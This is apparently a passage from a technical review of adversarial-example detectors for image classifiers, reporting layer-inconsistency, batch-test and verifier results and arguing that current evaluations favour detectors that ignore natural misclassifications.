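- **Recovery test:** small networks try to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers are suspect.
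- **Logit test:** the detector applies slight, learned changes to the image. An output that is unstable compared with how far the hidden activations move is suspect.

The detector uses clean images to convert each test result to a standard normal scale, then adds the squares. If the two converted results were independent, a 5% false alarm rate would put the threshold at about 6. A prediction that scored 2.5 on one test and 0 on the other would total 6.25, so the detector would reject it.

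Neither test needs attacked images for training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the two tests combined had an AUROC of 0.994 for PGD, 0.999 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.960 for the Square attack. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, their combined AUROC was above 0.999 for PGD but 0.912 for Carlini-Wagner. An AUROC of 0.994 corresponds to a separation of about 3.5, so the specialised adversarial detector in the budget example is realistic against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

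An informed attacker does much better. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false alarm rate, the classifier and detector together handled 75% of attacked images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range, but only 34% when the limit was 8/255 (about 3%). Raising the false alarm rate to 50% increased this to 81%, but few operators could reject half their clean inputs.

*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) uses a similar idea in the opposite direction. Its detector predicts the features of deeper layers from those of early layers and treats a large prediction error as a sign of an attack.

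### A test for batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of inputs rather than single ones. It uses two statistics to compare the hidden features of a batch with those of a clean reference set. The first measures how widely the features are spread across the batch. For the second, the method adds random noise to each image 200 times and measures how the features vary.

The method combines the two statistics and sets the threshold by shuffling the reference images and the batch together 100 times. It flags the batch if its real difference from the reference images exceeds 95% of the differences measured after shuffling. This limits the chance of flagging a clean batch to 5%, provided it comes from the same source as the reference set.

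On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the method detected every batch of 10 images attacked by PGD with changes of up to 4 brightness levels. When the PGD attacker knew about the test, the method still detected 82% of batches of 10 and nearly all batches of 20. When a Carlini-Wagner attacker knew about the test, it detected 45% of batches of 50. The researchers also tested the method on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

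Detection gets much harder as the share of attacked images falls. In batches of 50 images, the method flagged 90% of batches when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% of batches when 20% were attacked. In a separate test with a stronger attack, it flagged only 11% of batches of 1,000 images when 2% of the images were attacked.

A batch alarm also doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe a way to rank the images in a flagged batch, but their guarantee covers only the batch as a whole. They recommend using the test alongside detectors that judge single inputs. The test would work quite well as a separate security alert, because an alarm that only prompts someone to investigate rejects no predictions and so doesn't count towards the operator's limit on false rejections.

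Harmless changes in the data can also trigger the test. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs with the same classes as CIFAR-10, the two statistics flagged 8% and 10% of clean batches when used separately.

### Signature-guided training

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network, the verifier, to check a fixed classifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack produces images that fool the classifier, are designed to fool the verifier too, and have hidden activations similar to those of a genuine image of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original label while behaving as before on clean images.

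In use, the classifier predicts a class $\hat y$, and the detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to $\hat y$. The researchers set a separate threshold for each predicted class to reject 5% of clean calibration images. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 against attackers who knew about the verifier.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Clean images rejected | PGD errors caught | Carlini-Wagner errors caught |
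|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 5.6% | 43% | 4% |
| SVHN | 96.1% | 5.1% | 43% | 5% |
| STL-10 | 73.4% | 5.3% | 49% | 62% |

Catching 43% to 49% of informed PGD attacks is a large improvement on softmax confidence, which caught at most 3% when the attack targeted it instead. But this protection doesn't reliably extend to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the total change to the image and wasn't used in training. STL-10 may be an exception because its images are larger, so the same total change is smaller at each pixel.

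The improvement depends on training against attacks on the verifier itself, not on the signatures. When the researchers removed that training on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010. When they removed the signatures, the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.791 to 0.832, although the verifier was less accurate on clean images.

### When natural errors count as clean

None of these three studies reports how many natural errors its detector catches. All three also appear to treat natural errors as ordinary clean images:

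- **Layer inconsistency:** the detector learns what is normal from clean images without labels, so it can't leave out those that the classifier gets wrong. The description of the test doesn't mention removing them either.
- **Batch test:** Zhou and colleagues draw their clean images at random from the full test sets. Natural errors are therefore part of normal traffic, and the test should accept a batch with the usual number of them.
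- **Verifier:** Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack only images that the classifier got right, but they set the thresholds and measure false alarms on clean images whether or not the classifier is right.

Scoring detectors this way favours those that miss natural errors. Suppose two detectors each separate adversarial errors from correct predictions with a separation of 2.8. The first also scores natural errors higher than correct predictions, with a separation of 1.4, while the second scores them the same. If the classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong and each detector may reject 5% of clean images, the first catches 84% of adversarial errors and the second catches 88%.

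The gap widens as the classifier gets less accurate. At the STL-10 classifier's accuracy of 73.4%, the first detector's threshold would have to rise to about 2.38, and it would catch only 66% of adversarial errors, while the second would still catch 88%. A researcher comparing the two would choose the second, although it is useless for natural errors.

On STL-10, the verifier also caught at most a fifth of the natural errors at its published thresholds. The classifier got 26.6% of the clean images wrong, while the verifier rejected 5.3% of all clean images, so it would have reached a fifth only if every rejected image was a natural error. It might have caught many more if the researchers had set the thresholds using only images that the classifier got right, so this result doesn't show that the verifier's score is a poor signal for natural errors.

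The logit test in *A Few Large Shifts* may already respond to natural errors. Part of its score is the uncertainty of the output multiplied by how far the altered image's probabilities are from complete certainty in the predicted class. In a two-class network whose output stays the same when the image is altered, this product is about 19,000 times as large for a prediction with 60% confidence as for one with 99% confidence. If the hidden activations move equally far for both, the test should give the less confident prediction a far more suspicious score. Many natural errors have low confidence, so some of the detector's recorded false alarms may be natural errors that it correctly rejected. Researchers could check this without running new attacks by using the test images' existing labels to count natural errors separately.
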